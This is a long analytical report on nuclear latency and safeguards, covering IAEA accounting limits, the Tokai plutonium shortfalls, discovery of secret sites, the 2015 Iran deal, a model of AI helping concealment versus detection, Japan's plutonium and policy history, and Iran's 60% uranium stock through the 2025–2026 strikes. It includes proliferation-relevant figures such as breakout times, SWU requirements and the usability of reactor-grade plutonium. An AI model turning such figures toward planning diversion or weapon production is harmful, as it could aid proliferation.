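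Closing the accounts more often reduces only the random part of this error. A month's output would be about 670 kg, with an error of 6.7 kg. If the monthly errors were random, they would partly cancel out and leave about 23 kg over the year. But a badly calibrated instrument errs in the same direction every month, and the IAEA notes that repeating a measurement does not reduce this kind of error. The agency also describes how a state could exploit the uncertainty by removing material without falsifying the accounts, in the hope that the recorded loss would pass for measurement error. The 80 kg is a limit on accounting alone, because the state would still have to get the plutonium past cameras and radiation monitors.

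Japan's older and smaller plant at Tokai had trouble of this kind. In January 2003 the Japanese government announced that the plant had produced 206 kg less plutonium than expected since it opened in 1977 (The Japan Times, *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short*, 2003). That was enough for 25 bombs, according to the newspaper Dawn, and about 3% of the roughly 6.9 tonnes the plant had extracted. The expected figure was an estimate of how much plutonium the used fuel had contained, which is harder to determine than the amount in a vault.

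The IAEA said it remained confident that nobody had diverted any nuclear material. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reported that the agency had agreed with Japan in 1996 to take random samples of the plant's highly radioactive liquid waste, and that it expected the corrected amounts to match its own data. In April the government blamed a calculation error and cut the shortfall to 59 kg (The Japan Times, *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised*, 2003). That is less than 1% of the plutonium extracted, but still seven significant quantities. Nothing in the public record suggests that Japan took any of it, but the accounts alone could not have ruled that out, and the corrected version took a quarter of a century to produce.

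According to The Independent's *Japan's missing plutonium* (1994), a plant at Tokai that made reactor fuel from plutonium had 70 kg unaccounted for that year, and an American group, the Nuclear Control Institute, asked the State Department to seek its closure. Japanese officials said the plutonium had collected as dust inside 17 glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle it. The anti-nuclear newsletter Nuclear Monitor, in *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994), quoted a spokesman for the operator as saying he had never expected so much to stick there. *Japan's Plutonium Inventory for 2005*, by the Japanese campaign group CNIC, gives a much smaller discrepancy of 0.6 kg at the Tokai reprocessing plant.

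### Finding what a state has not declared

Accurate accounts of declared material are little help against a state that also has a secret programme. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's research centre at Tuwaitha and accounted for its reactor fuel, while Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in other buildings at the same centre. Iraq's main method was electromagnetic separation, a Manhattan Project technique that uses huge amounts of electricity. Most specialists thought it was obsolete. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council let inspectors go wherever they wanted. With help from a defector and American satellite images, they found the equipment and photographed some of it as Iraqi trucks carried it away.

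According to *Safeguards Culture* (Bytchkov and Carlson, 2024), the most significant changes to the safeguards system came after 1991. In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to check whether a state's declarations were complete as well as correct. One new method was environmental sampling. Inspectors wipe equipment and walls with ultraclean cotton cloths, and laboratories pick out particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across and measure their isotopes. If a plant has declared enrichment to 5% and a particle is 60% uranium-235, the state has to explain it. To rule out contamination, inspectors may first wipe their own hands and clothes.

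The Additional Protocol followed in 1997, and a state must agree to it separately. It requires the state to report on uranium mines, certain nuclear wastes, and some work that involves no nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts. It also gives inspectors access to more places, usually with 24 hours' notice. Inspectors may take environmental samples at a particular location, but the IAEA's Board of Governors must approve the method and procedures before they can sample across a wide area.

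The best-known secret sites came to light as follows.

| Site | Work on it began | Exposed | Who found it | Condition when found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's electromagnetic plants | Early 1980s | 1991 | Inspectors with wartime powers, a defector, American intelligence | Partly running, with very little product |
| Natanz, Iran (enrichment) | About 2001 | August 2002 | An Iranian exile group, in public; Western intelligence probably knew earlier | Under construction |
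| Al Kibar, Syria (reactor) | About 2001 | 2007 | Israeli intelligence | Nearly finished; Israel bombed it |
| Fordow, Iran (enrichment) | By 2007 | September 2009 | American, British and French intelligence | Under construction |

Routine inspections did not uncover any of these cases first. Iran did tell the IAEA about Fordow a few days before the three Western governments announced it, apparently because it had learned that they knew. North Korea is the main exception to this pattern. In 1992 the IAEA found from its own samples that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared.

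Inspectors have done much better once someone has told them where to look. Iran refurbished the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran before it let them take samples in 2003, but they still found particles of enriched uranium. Iran then admitted that it had tested centrifuges there. Syria cleared the wreckage at Al Kibar and put up a new building, but inspectors found uranium particles in 2008. The IAEA later concluded that the site had very likely been a reactor.

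Three of the four discoveries came before the plant was working, early enough for other governments to act. They look much later when counted from the start of the programme, since Iran had begun work on centrifuges in 1985, 17 years before the exiles exposed Natanz. Iran could argue that it did not yet have to declare Natanz, because it still followed an older rule that required a state to report a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. It had no such excuse for the uranium it had already used in secret. Nobody can calculate a detection rate from this record, because the number of undiscovered sites is unknown.

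### What the 2015 deal added

The 2015 Iran deal was meant to make an open breakout quicker to detect and a secret one harder to prepare. At Natanz, the IAEA installed monitors on the pipes to measure the gas's enrichment continuously. Inspectors had previously relied mainly on samples sent to a laboratory, which could take weeks to analyse. Under the deal, they could also enter the plant daily. Iran's breakout time was then about a year, so if it had started enriching above the 3.67% limit, governments would have had most of that year to respond.

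The IAEA was also to monitor Iran's production of rotor tubes and bellows, the main moving parts of a centrifuge, for 20 years, and its output of uranium ore concentrate for 25 years. These measures mattered most for secret plants, which inspectors might otherwise have discovered only after Iran had built them. To supply a secret plant, Iran would have had to divert parts and uranium from a monitored supply or build a second, hidden supply of both, and each extra step gave inspectors and intelligence services another chance to notice. This monitoring is probably the deal's best answer to the complaint that limits on declared plants don't cover secret ones.

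Monitoring centrifuge parts only worked if it was continuous. Inspectors can weigh a stock of uranium again after a gap, but they cannot easily tell how many centrifuges a state made while the cameras were off. Iran stopped most of the extra monitoring in 2021, and inspectors lost access to its bombed enrichment sites in June 2025.

The deal also set a deadline for disputes over access, which the Additional Protocol does not. If the IAEA asked to see a suspicious site, Iran had 14 days to satisfy the agency. A commission of the deal's parties then had seven days to decide what Iran must do, by a vote of five of its eight members if necessary, and Iran had three days to comply. Critics objected that the total of 24 days was long enough to clean up a site. The Kalaye Electric case suggests that it would often be too short to remove every trace of uranium, but the objection is stronger for weapons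 research that uses no nuclear material, since a team could move computers and test equipment in an afternoon.

How much those 24 days matter also depends on the breakout time. They are about 7% of a one-year breakout time but more than three times the "less than one week" that American intelligence estimated in May 2025. The same access rule would therefore have been adequate in 2016 but nearly useless against a breakout using Iran's later stock of uranium enriched to 60%.

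### A model of AI, concealment and detection

Artificial intelligence could help both a state with a secret programme and the people looking for it. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, suggest that language models could replace some of the expertise needed to design centrifuge cascades or warheads, and that 3D printing might supply parts that export controls now restrict. Those looking for the programme can use AI to search satellite images and trade records for signs of a hidden plant. Allison and Herzog expect concealment to improve steadily, because commercial demand drives the technology, and detection to improve in jumps, usually after a crisis.

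Their model gives concealment a score P and detection a score D, and calculates the chance of detecting a secret attempt from the gap between them:

Chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + exp(0.4 × (P − D)))

P starts at 20 and can rise to 120. D starts at 50, then rises by five points in year three and four more in year seven. In a "moonshot" programme, D instead rises by 32 points over six years, and the factor 0.4 increases to 0.6. Together, states make 0.05 secret attempts a year. Some runs include what Allison and Herzog call opportunism, in which this rate can rise up to fourfold once concealment is far ahead. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years.

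| Growth of concealment | Ordinary detection | Moonshot | Ordinary, with opportunism | Moonshot, with opportunism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 3 years at first | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| Doubles every 25 months at first | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Doubles every 7 months at first | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog acknowledge that all of these inputs are assumptions, and offer the model as a way to structure the problem, not as a forecast. The scores have no units, and the seven-month doubling time comes from measures of general AI capability. Nobody has shown that a state's ability to hide a centrifuge plant improves at a similar rate. One objection, from the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, is that states struggle to absorb new technology into nuclear programmes. Allison and Herzog reply that commercial AI is already so common that many states will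 have people who can use it. Their reply may hold for the design work, but the state still has to obtain uranium and run the centrifuges.

Some of the model's inputs also fit the history badly. With a starting gap of 30 points, the model makes detection almost certain today, although Iraq hid its programme for most of a decade. Allison and Herzog justify the 0.4 with the IAEA's 90% detection target, but that target is meant for planning checks on declared material and doesn't measure the chance of finding a secret plant. They check the attempt rate against four secret programmes discovered since 1991, but that count omits Libya and cannot include undiscovered programmes. The model also allows only one chance to detect each attempt, whereas a real programme runs for years.

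In the fastest case, the assumptions nearly determine the result. Concealment overtakes detection after about 13 months, and the chance of detection soon falls to its 10% floor. From then on, 0.05 attempts a year, each with a 90% chance of going undetected, gives about 0.4 undetected attempts by the end of the decade, which is the model's result. The moonshot delays the crossover by only about four months, because its detectors never score above 82 while concealment rises toward 120.

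By Allison and Herzog's own equation, raising the detection floor from 10% to 15% would reduce the risk in the fastest cases by only about 6%, not by half as they write, because the risk is proportional to the share of attempts that escape the floor. They also conclude that if concealment improves this quickly, governments would gain more from controlling the technology and reducing states' reasons for wanting a bomb than from buying better detectors. That follows from their model, but only because, in the model, AI improves concealment much faster than detection.

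## Japan: the means to build a weapon and the decision not to

Japan is the usual example of a state that could build nuclear weapons and has chosen not to. It has more separated plutonium than any other country without nuclear weapons. *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) puts the stock at about 44.4 tonnes at the end of 2025. About 9.9 tonnes of this was in Japan, 21.7 tonnes in Britain and 12.8 tonnes in France, where plants had reprocessed used fuel for Japanese utilities. The plutonium in Japan alone amounts to about 1,240 significant quantities of 8 kg each.

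### Plutonium, enrichment and rockets

Japan's breakout time by the plutonium route is close to zero, although a weapon designer would not choose the plutonium it has. About seven tonnes of the domestic stock is mixed uranium-plutonium oxide, mostly powder, and most of the rest is in finished reactor fuel. A weapons team would have to separate the plutonium from the uranium and turn it into metal. According to the Cabinet Office, only 67% of the plutonium is fissile (plutonium-239 and plutonium-241), whereas weapons-grade plutonium is usually at least 93% plutonium-239.

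Much of the remainder is plutonium-240, which emits neutrons spontaneously. These neutrons can start the chain reaction too early, so that the bomb blows itself apart before much of the plutonium has fissioned. The U.S. Department of Energy nevertheless concluded in 1997 that a simple first-generation design using reactor-grade plutonium would reliably yield one or a few kilotons (the Nagasaki bomb yielded about 21), and that more skilled designers could do better.

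Japan separated no plutonium in 2025 and used none in its reactors. Its domestic stock rose by 1.3 tonnes because a shipment of fuel made from Japanese plutonium arrived from France. Any large new supply would come from the reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, in Aomori prefecture. Its owner, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, began construction in 1993 and meant to finish in 1997. The company has since postponed completion 27 times, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026). The deadline is now the end of March 2027. The government stands by that date, but Aomori's governor says the plant will "definitely" be late again.

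Even if the Rokkasho plant is completed on time, it would not produce plutonium immediately. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026) shows that the company plans to produce the first 0.6 tonnes in the second half of fiscal 2027 (October 2027 to March 2028) and 3.2 tonnes a year by fiscal 2030. The plant would then process 400 tonnes of used fuel a year, half the maximum capacity that Nuclear Engineering International reports.

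Rokkasho also has a commercial enrichment plant, which opened in 1992 and uses Japanese centrifuges. It has long run far below its licensed capacity of about 1.05 million SWU a year, and in the mid-2010s its new machines in service had a capacity of only about 75,000 SWU a year. Once rearranged for the purpose, even those machines could enrich enough natural uranium for one bomb, which takes about 4,800 SWU, in a little over three weeks. Because the plant is declared, inspectors would have a good chance of noticing the change.

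To deliver a weapon, Japan could draw on its solid-fuel space rockets, the M-V, which flew from 1997 to 2006, and the smaller Epsilon, which first flew in 2013. A solid-fuel rocket can stand loaded for years and launch at short notice, so armed forces prefer solid fuel for missiles. Japanese engineers have also brought capsules from asteroid missions back through the atmosphere. But Japan would still have to develop an accurate warhead and a launch system that can survive an attack, neither of which a space launcher needs. Engines for an improved Epsilon exploded in ground tests in 2023 and 2024.

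Japan's supercomputers would also save a weapons program less time than their speed suggests. Its Fugaku machine was the fastest in the world from 2020 to 2022, and a weapons team could use such a machine to simulate an implosion. But American weapons laboratories check their simulations against data from more than a thousand nuclear tests, and Japan has no such data of its own.

### How the policy formed

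The Atomic Energy Basic Act of 1955 restricts Japanese nuclear work to peaceful purposes. In 1957 Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi told parliament that the constitution did not rule out nuclear weapons for self-defence, and later governments have kept that interpretation. The question became urgent when China tested its first bomb in October 1964. That December Prime Minister Eisaku Sato told the American ambassador that if the other side had nuclear weapons, it was only common sense to have them oneself. In January 1965 President Lyndon Johnson assured Sato that Japan could rely on the American nuclear deterrent.

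In December 1967 Sato announced what became the three non-nuclear principles: Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or permit their introduction into the country. Early in 1968 he presented the principles as one of four nuclear policies; another was to rely on American deterrence. Parliament confirmed the principles in a 1971 resolution (Lu 2026, *Revising the Three Non-Nuclear Principles*), but they remain a policy and are not written into law.

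While Sato was making these promises, his government was secretly studying whether to build nuclear weapons. The cabinet's intelligence office commissioned a group of academics, who delivered reports in 1968 and 1970. The Asahi Shimbun disclosed them in 1994, and the political scientist Yuri Kase analysed them in a 2001 article. The first report found that Japan could make a small number of plutonium bombs without great difficulty, but that a credible missile force would be much harder to build. The second advised against building nuclear weapons because Japan's people and industry were so concentrated in a few cities that the country would be extremely vulnerable in a nuclear exchange, and because a weapons programme would alarm its neighbours, damage its relations with Washington and divide the public.

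A foreign-ministry planning paper of September 1969 proposed that Japan should not possess nuclear weapons for the time being, but should always keep the economic and technical potential to make them and ensure that other countries did not interfere with that potential. The newspaper Mainichi Shimbun reported its contents in 1994, and the ministry released it in 2010. An internal planning committee wrote the paper, and no public record shows that a cabinet adopted it. Still, officials who helped make foreign policy wrote down a case for hedging a few months before Japan signed the NPT in February 1970. Japan then took six years to ratify the treaty.

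In 1977 Japan clashed openly with the United States over reprocessing. Its plant at Tokai was ready to start when the new American president, Jimmy Carter, turned against commercial reprocessing. Japan needed American consent because the United States had supplied the fuel. Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda's government, mindful of the 1973 oil crisis, considered the plant vital to Japan's energy supply. In September the two governments agreed that Tokai could process up to 99 tonnes of fuel over two years. Japan later adopted a method that mixes the plutonium with uranium before it leaves the plant as powder, partly to meet American concerns. The mixture is less convenient for making a weapon than plutonium alone, though a team with a chemical laboratory could separate the two.

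Under a new cooperation agreement that took effect in 1988, the United States consented in advance to 30 years of Japanese reprocessing. This spared Japan the repeated negotiations that had followed the Tokai dispute, and South Korea has long wanted the same arrangement. When the 30 years ended in July 2018, the agreement continued automatically, but either government can now end it with six months' notice.

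That same month the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, a government advisory body, adopted a policy of reducing the plutonium stock. The Japan Times (2019) reported that the stock fell by 1.6 tonnes during 2018, to 45.7 tonnes. Over the next seven years it fell by only another 1.3 tonnes. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) expects reactors to use about 0.7 tonnes in fiscal 2026, while Rokkasho recovers none. If Rokkasho reached 3.2 tonnes a year and the reactors still used 0.7, the stock would grow by 2.5 tonnes a year and pass its 2017 level in about 14 months. To keep its promise, the government would have to limit the plant's output or find more reactors that can burn the fuel.

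### Deliberate hedge or bureaucratic inertia

Richard Samuels and James Schoff argue in *Japan's Nuclear Hedge* (2013) that Japanese leaders have deliberately kept open the option of building a bomb, and that they reconsider it when threats grow or American protection looks less certain. The 1969 planning paper and some politicians' remarks support this view. Ichiro Ozawa, then an opposition leader, said in 2002 that Japan had enough plutonium at its power plants for thousands of warheads. Shigeru Ishiba, a former defence minister who became prime minister in 2024, said in 2011 that he did not want Japan to have nuclear weapons, but that its civilian reactors would let it make a warhead quickly and so served as a tacit deterrent. In 2012 parliament added national security to the aims in the Atomic Energy Basic Act, though the government denied that this opened the way to military use.

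These remarks show that some influential people value the option to build a weapon. They are weaker evidence that anyone built the plants for that reason, because a politician can find a military use for an industry that others created to produce electricity.

Jacques Hymans puts much more weight on domestic institutions. In *Veto Players, Nuclear Energy, and Nonproliferation* (2011), he argues that Japan has accumulated many actors who can block a change in nuclear policy, including ministries, private utilities and local governments. A prime minister who wanted a bomb would need many of them to cooperate. An attempt to abandon reprocessing would face much the same obstacle, so a large stock of plutonium can persist even if nobody wants it for weapons.

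The owner of the Rokkasho reprocessing plant draws up an operating plan, and a separate organisation responsible for reprocessing uses it to prepare its own. According to the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026), that organisation needs approval from the Minister of Economy, Trade and Industry, who asks the commission for its view. The nuclear safety regulator decides separately whether the plant meets its standards. At the end of April 2026, the owner had yet to finish 26 of the roughly 700 items it had to explain to the regulator, according to Jiji Press. The owner also wants to wait until the plant is complete before running a performance test of the furnace that seals radioactive waste in glass, but the regulator may refuse.

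The project's funding also helps keep it alive, because the owner can survive delays that would ruin an ordinary business. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's never ending reprocessing saga* (2023) explains that utilities pay a reprocessing fee on each year's used fuel whether or not the plant runs, and that they pass the cost of delays to their customers.

Cancelling the plant would also leave the utilities with a storage problem. Associated Press' *Japan reactor restart sparks fresh fears over nuclear waste storage* (2026) reports that Japan is running out of room for used fuel even as the government seeks more nuclear power. Japan has restarted 15 reactors since the Fukushima accident of 2011, and its 2025 energy plan calls for the greatest possible use of existing plants, according to *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026*. Aomori agreed to take used fuel on the understanding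 that Rokkasho would reprocess it. Under a 1998 agreement, the owner must consider removing the fuel if the project fails. In 2012 the government proposed to end nuclear power during the 2030s but, after strong objections from Aomori, said it would continue reprocessing. Continuing to reprocess fuel while ending nuclear power made little sense as energy policy. An advocate of the hedging explanation would say Japan wanted to keep the option of building a weapon, but the fuel already stored in Aomori is enough to explain the decision.

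Hymans's account explains more of what Japan has done. A government that wanted a quick route to the bomb would be unlikely to leave 78% of its plutonium in Europe or wait three decades for a reprocessing plant. In 2016 Japan sent the United States 331 kg of plutonium from a research facility, including material much better suited to weapons than its power-reactor plutonium. Its experimental fast reactor, Joyo, a type that can produce high-grade plutonium, has been idle since 2007, and Jiji Press' *JAEA Postpones Restart of Fast Reactor Joyo Again* reports another delay. There is also no public evidence that Japan has worked on a weapon design, although doing so would be the easiest way for a hedging government to save time.

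Many institutions can obstruct a civilian nuclear project in Japan, but they might have less power in an emergency. A government that believed the country was in danger could override safety reviews, and it would not need the Rokkasho reprocessing plant because Japan already has ample plutonium. Samuels and Schoff may therefore be right that some leaders would turn to the nuclear option in a crisis, even if that option has survived mainly through inertia.

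### Why the estimates run from months to years

Joe Biden, then the American vice president, said in 2016 that Japan could acquire nuclear weapons "virtually overnight". Outside analysts more often say six months to a year. An internal Japanese study, reported by the newspaper Sankei Shimbun in December 2006, estimated that a prototype of a small warhead would take three to five years, 200 to 300 billion yen and several hundred engineers. Yasuhiro Nakasone, who ran the Defence Agency in 1970 and later became prime minister, recalled in his memoirs that a study from his time there had estimated five years and 200 billion yen, and had found that Japan had nowhere to test.

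| Estimate | What it covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA conversion time | Metal bomb parts from plutonium oxide, with all facilities and other components ready | 1–3 weeks |
| Outside analysts | Usually a first device made from existing plutonium | 6–12 months |
| Government study reported in 2006 | New plutonium facilities and a prototype warhead small enough for a missile | 3–5 years |
| Defence Agency study of about 1970 | Nuclear armament, with no test site available | 5 years |

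Much of the difference between the estimates comes from the choice of plutonium. The study reported in 2006 called for a new graphite-moderated reactor, a type that makes plutonium-239 efficiently, and a line to reprocess its used fuel, so Japan would have produced new, high-grade material. Most short estimates assume that Japan would use the plutonium it already has. That would avoid years of construction, but this plutonium is hotter, more radioactive and more likely to start its chain reaction early. Using it would also break Japan's promises to the countries that supplied the original uranium on condition of peaceful use.

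Most of the remaining difference between the estimates comes from the kind of weapon they assume. A first device could be large, and its builders might accept an uncertain yield. A missile warhead has to be compact and survive launch and re-entry. A force meant to deter China would also have to survive a first strike, which probably means basing it at sea. Even the longer estimates don't cover such a force, which would take Japan well over five years if it also had to design the submarines.

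The short estimates rarely list the work involved. Six months is conceivable for a crude device if the design and explosive components already exist, but nobody has shown that they do in Japan. Without them, a year or two seems more reasonable for a first device, provided the government made the project a priority and accepted reactor-grade plutonium. The 2006 range remains plausible for a warhead that a military planner would trust, though it may be too short without a test.

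### What has held the decision in place

Of Japan's reasons for not building a bomb, the American guarantee is the most clearly documented. Sato raised the idea of a bomb after China's test, received Johnson's assurance a month later, and then explicitly tied his non-nuclear policy to American deterrence. The academics who reported to his government in 1968 and 1970 also took American protection into account when they advised against a Japanese bomb. This suggests that a loss of confidence in Washington would make Japan reconsider faster than any change at Rokkasho would. Japan might still have decided against a bomb without the guarantee, since the same academics found several other reasons not to build one.

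Inspection has a more limited effect. In June 2026 the IAEA again concluded that all nuclear material in Japan had remained in peaceful use, according to Japan's Cabinet Office. In 2025, when the reprocessing plants were idle, the plants' accounts differed from the measured stock by only 3.2 kg. The much larger shortfall at Tokai arose when that plant was separating plutonium. Inspectors make it hard for Japan to begin secretly with declared material, and their reports give other countries a reason to believe its promises. But they could not stop a government that chose to act openly, and with plutonium even a timely warning might leave other governments almost no time to respond.

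In an Asahi Shimbun poll in April 2026, 75% of respondents wanted to keep the principles and 21% wanted to revise them (Johnson, 2026, *Japan 'cannot avoid' nuclear weapons debate, defense chief Koizumi says*, The Japan Times). The question covered all the principles together, so the 21% figure does not measure support for a Japanese bomb. Some of those respondents may want only to let American ships carry nuclear weapons into port.

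Leaving the NPT would also do Japan serious harm. It imports its uranium, and its suppliers could cut off deliveries and demand the return of material and equipment. Japan might be able to bear the loss of fuel alone, because it ran without nuclear power for almost two years after September 2013. The larger risk is that sanctions, a breach with the United States and a hostile reaction from China would all come before Japan had a usable weapon. Because Japan depends on trade and on an ally for its defence, those months or years of exposure probably deter it more than the cost of the programme.

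These restraints depend on one another. If the United States withdrew its protection, Japan would lose less by defying the United States, and the Japanese public might change its mind about nuclear weapons. Japan's long record of restraint is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave without the alliance, which it has had ever since it began building a nuclear industry.

### The debate of 2025 and 2026

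In December 2025 an official who advised Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi on security told reporters that he personally thought Japan should have nuclear weapons. The remark caused an uproar, and the government's chief spokesman reaffirmed Japan's three non-nuclear principles. In July 2026 Defence Minister Shinjiro Koizumi said that nuclear weapons were a topic Japan "cannot avoid". Johnson notes that serving cabinet members rarely raise the subject. Koizumi cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the subsequent changes in French and Finnish nuclear policy, and called for a debate without taboos, but he did not call for Japan to build a bomb.

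The practical decision before the government concerned American weapons. Japan was due to revise its National Security Strategy, National Defence Strategy and Defence Buildup Programme by the end of 2026. *Rethinking Japan's National Defense* explains that the previous revision, in 2022, had already approved weapons for striking back at an enemy's territory. Under the existing security strategy, Japan will continue to observe the non-nuclear principles.

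In October Takaichi said the wording on the introduction of nuclear weapons was still under consideration, according to *Takaichi's claim on nuclear policy wording* (Sun, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times that cites the Japanese broadcaster TBS. By early November Kyodo News was reporting that the leading option was to keep the three non-nuclear principles and add an exception for emergencies, according to Xinhua's *Japan mulls allowing nuclear weapons entry in emergencies in security policy review* (2026). Xinhua's *Senior Japanese official calls for allowing nuclear weapons into Japan in emergencies* (2026) reports that a senior official then backed an explicit exception, and that the governing parties opened talks on the security policy documents on 10 November. The talks were also expected to cover nuclear-powered submarines.

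The exception would write an existing position into a formal strategy. In March 2010 Foreign Minister Katsuya Okada told a parliamentary committee that if Japan's security depended on a temporary visit by an American ship carrying nuclear weapons, the government of the day would have to decide whether to allow it and explain the decision to the public. Every later government has kept that position, according to Blueconomy's *Giappone, il governo accelera sulla revisione dei principi non nucleari*. Takaichi's coalition partner, the Japan Innovation Party, wants the rule reconsidered because American submarines may in future carry nuclear cruise missiles.

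Japan had already made such an exception in secret during the Cold War. A foreign-ministry panel confirmed in 2010 that an understanding with Washington had let nuclear-armed American ships call at Japanese ports. Lu, writing for China's state news agency, treats a formal exception as the easiest first step towards a nuclear-armed Japan. North Korea's state news agency makes a similar accusation, but Fakti's *Pyongyang* points out that the proposal does not mean Japan has decided to acquire its own weapons. The Cold War arrangement is some evidence against Lu's prediction, since Japan tolerated the visits for years without building a bomb.

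A visiting ship carrying American nuclear weapons would not change Japan's nuclear latency, because the United States would keep control of the weapons and Japan would gain no bomb material, warhead design or test data. If the visits made American protection more credible, they could weaken the case for a Japanese bomb. They could also make the other two principles look easier to revise. In late November the Asahi Shimbun reported that the government might remove a reference to the principles from its rules on arms exports, according to Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026). Some of the newspaper's sources feared that people would see the removal as indifference to the principles.

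As of those late-November reports, the government had not announced the final wording of the security documents. The option under discussion would leave unchanged the promises not to possess or produce nuclear weapons.

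## Iran: a latent program that was attacked

When Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear plants in June 2025, Iran had enriched enough uranium for about ten bombs. It had not built a weapon, and American intelligence agencies thought it was not trying to. By the IAEA's measure, the plutonium stored in Japan would be enough for more than a hundred times as many bombs, yet nobody proposes attacking Japan's nuclear plant at Rokkasho. Iran's latency did not prevent the attack and may have helped provoke it.

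### How the stock of 60% uranium grew

Shortly before the 2015 deal, Iran would have needed two or three months to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The deal's limits raised this to about a year. President Donald Trump announced the American withdrawal in May 2018, and from July 2019 the IAEA found Iran exceeding some of the limits, according to the Congressional Research Service. Iran began enriching uranium to 60% in April 2021, a few days after an explosion at its Natanz enrichment plant that it blamed on Israel. The IAEA says no other state without nuclear weapons has enriched uranium to that level.

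The figures below come from the IAEA's quarterly reports. One significant quantity takes about 42 kg of uranium at 60%.

| Date | Stock of 60% uranium | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 17.7 kg | 0.4 |
| August 2022 | 55.6 kg | 1.3 |
| August 2023 | 121.6 kg | 2.9 |
| October 2024 | 182.3 kg | 4.3 |
| February 2025 | 274.8 kg | 6.5 |
| May 2025 | 408.6 kg | 9.7 |
| 13 June 2025 | 440.9 kg | 10.5 |

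The stock grew unevenly. In the summer of 2023, while Iran and the United States were negotiating a prisoner exchange, Iran slowed production and diluted some of its 60% uranium, according to *Iran Could Have Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days* (Bernard, 2023). Production sped up sharply after the IAEA's board censured Iran in November 2024, and the stock more than doubled between October and May.

Breakout time had reached its low point well before then. American officials put it at as little as a week in 2022. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated 12 days in September 2023, USIP's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program* gives two weeks or less for late 2024, and the Defense Intelligence Agency said less than a week in May 2025. Because breakout time covers only the first bomb, it hardly changed while the stock grew from one bomb's worth to ten. The larger stock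 still mattered, because a single cascade of 170 centrifuges, at 6 SWU a year each, could have turned all of it into weapons-grade uranium in less than seven months.

Iran did all this without any known decision to build a bomb. According to the Congressional Research Service, American intelligence agencies said publicly in 2025 that Iran was not building one and that its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorized the weapons program he suspended in 2003. That April, the Institute for Science and International Security's *The Iran Threat Geiger Counter* rated the danger at 157 out of 180 and warned that Iran's leaders might begin a secret crash program at any moment. This warning is compatible with the agencies' assessment of Iran's current activity because it concerned what Iran could start to do.

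### The wars of 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations because it had failed since 2019 to properly explain undeclared nuclear material at several sites. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States joined on 22 June with strikes on Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Israel also killed more than a dozen Iranian nuclear scientists.

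The twelve-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants. Trump called the program "obliterated", and Iranian officials said enrichment had stopped. But the uranium enriched to 60% probably survived, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports that Israel also hit a uranium conversion plant at Isfahan. This may have slowed any work on a weapon, because a weapon needs the uranium in metal form.

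In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. Later that month European governments restored the UN sanctions that the 2015 deal had suspended, and in November Iran declared the Cairo agreement over. American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva in February 2026. Their third round of talks that year ended on 26 February without a deal, but an Omani mediator expected technical talks the following week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*.

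The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February. The first strikes killed Khamenei, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. On 29 March a strike severely damaged the heavy-water plant at Khondab, part of the plutonium side of the program. Intense fighting lasted until April.

In June, Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum that left the fate of Iran's enriched uranium to a final agreement. One option was to dilute it inside Iran under IAEA supervision. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July. These dates come from the Iranian news site Tabnak's Persian version of an IAEA report, *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). American and Iranian forces were still exchanging strikes in mid-November, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear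 material* (2026).

Little is publicly certain about how far the two wars set Iran back. JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* attributes that estimate to American intelligence in 2026. Particle.news' *U.S. Intelligence Says Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time Remains Unchanged* adds that the estimate had not changed since the summer of 2025 and that it includes building a usable device. It is therefore not comparable with the "less than one week" of May 2025, which covered only the uranium. USIP's estimate for late 2024 is several months to more than a year for a warhead fitted to a missile. That is a harder task than building a first device, so the figures do not measure the delay, but they give no sign that the strikes added years.

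Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said in October 2026 that he saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild its damaged nuclear plants. The main uncertainties are what survived the attacks and what Iran may have built elsewhere.

### What inspectors can no longer verify

The IAEA last verified the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% before the June 2025 strikes, although its guidelines call for monthly checks. The agency has also lost track of 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. About 6,000 kg of that was enriched to up to 5%. One cascade of 170 centrifuges would need about ten months to make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb from 5% material, but about 20 days from 60% material, so the 60% stock is a much more urgent concern.

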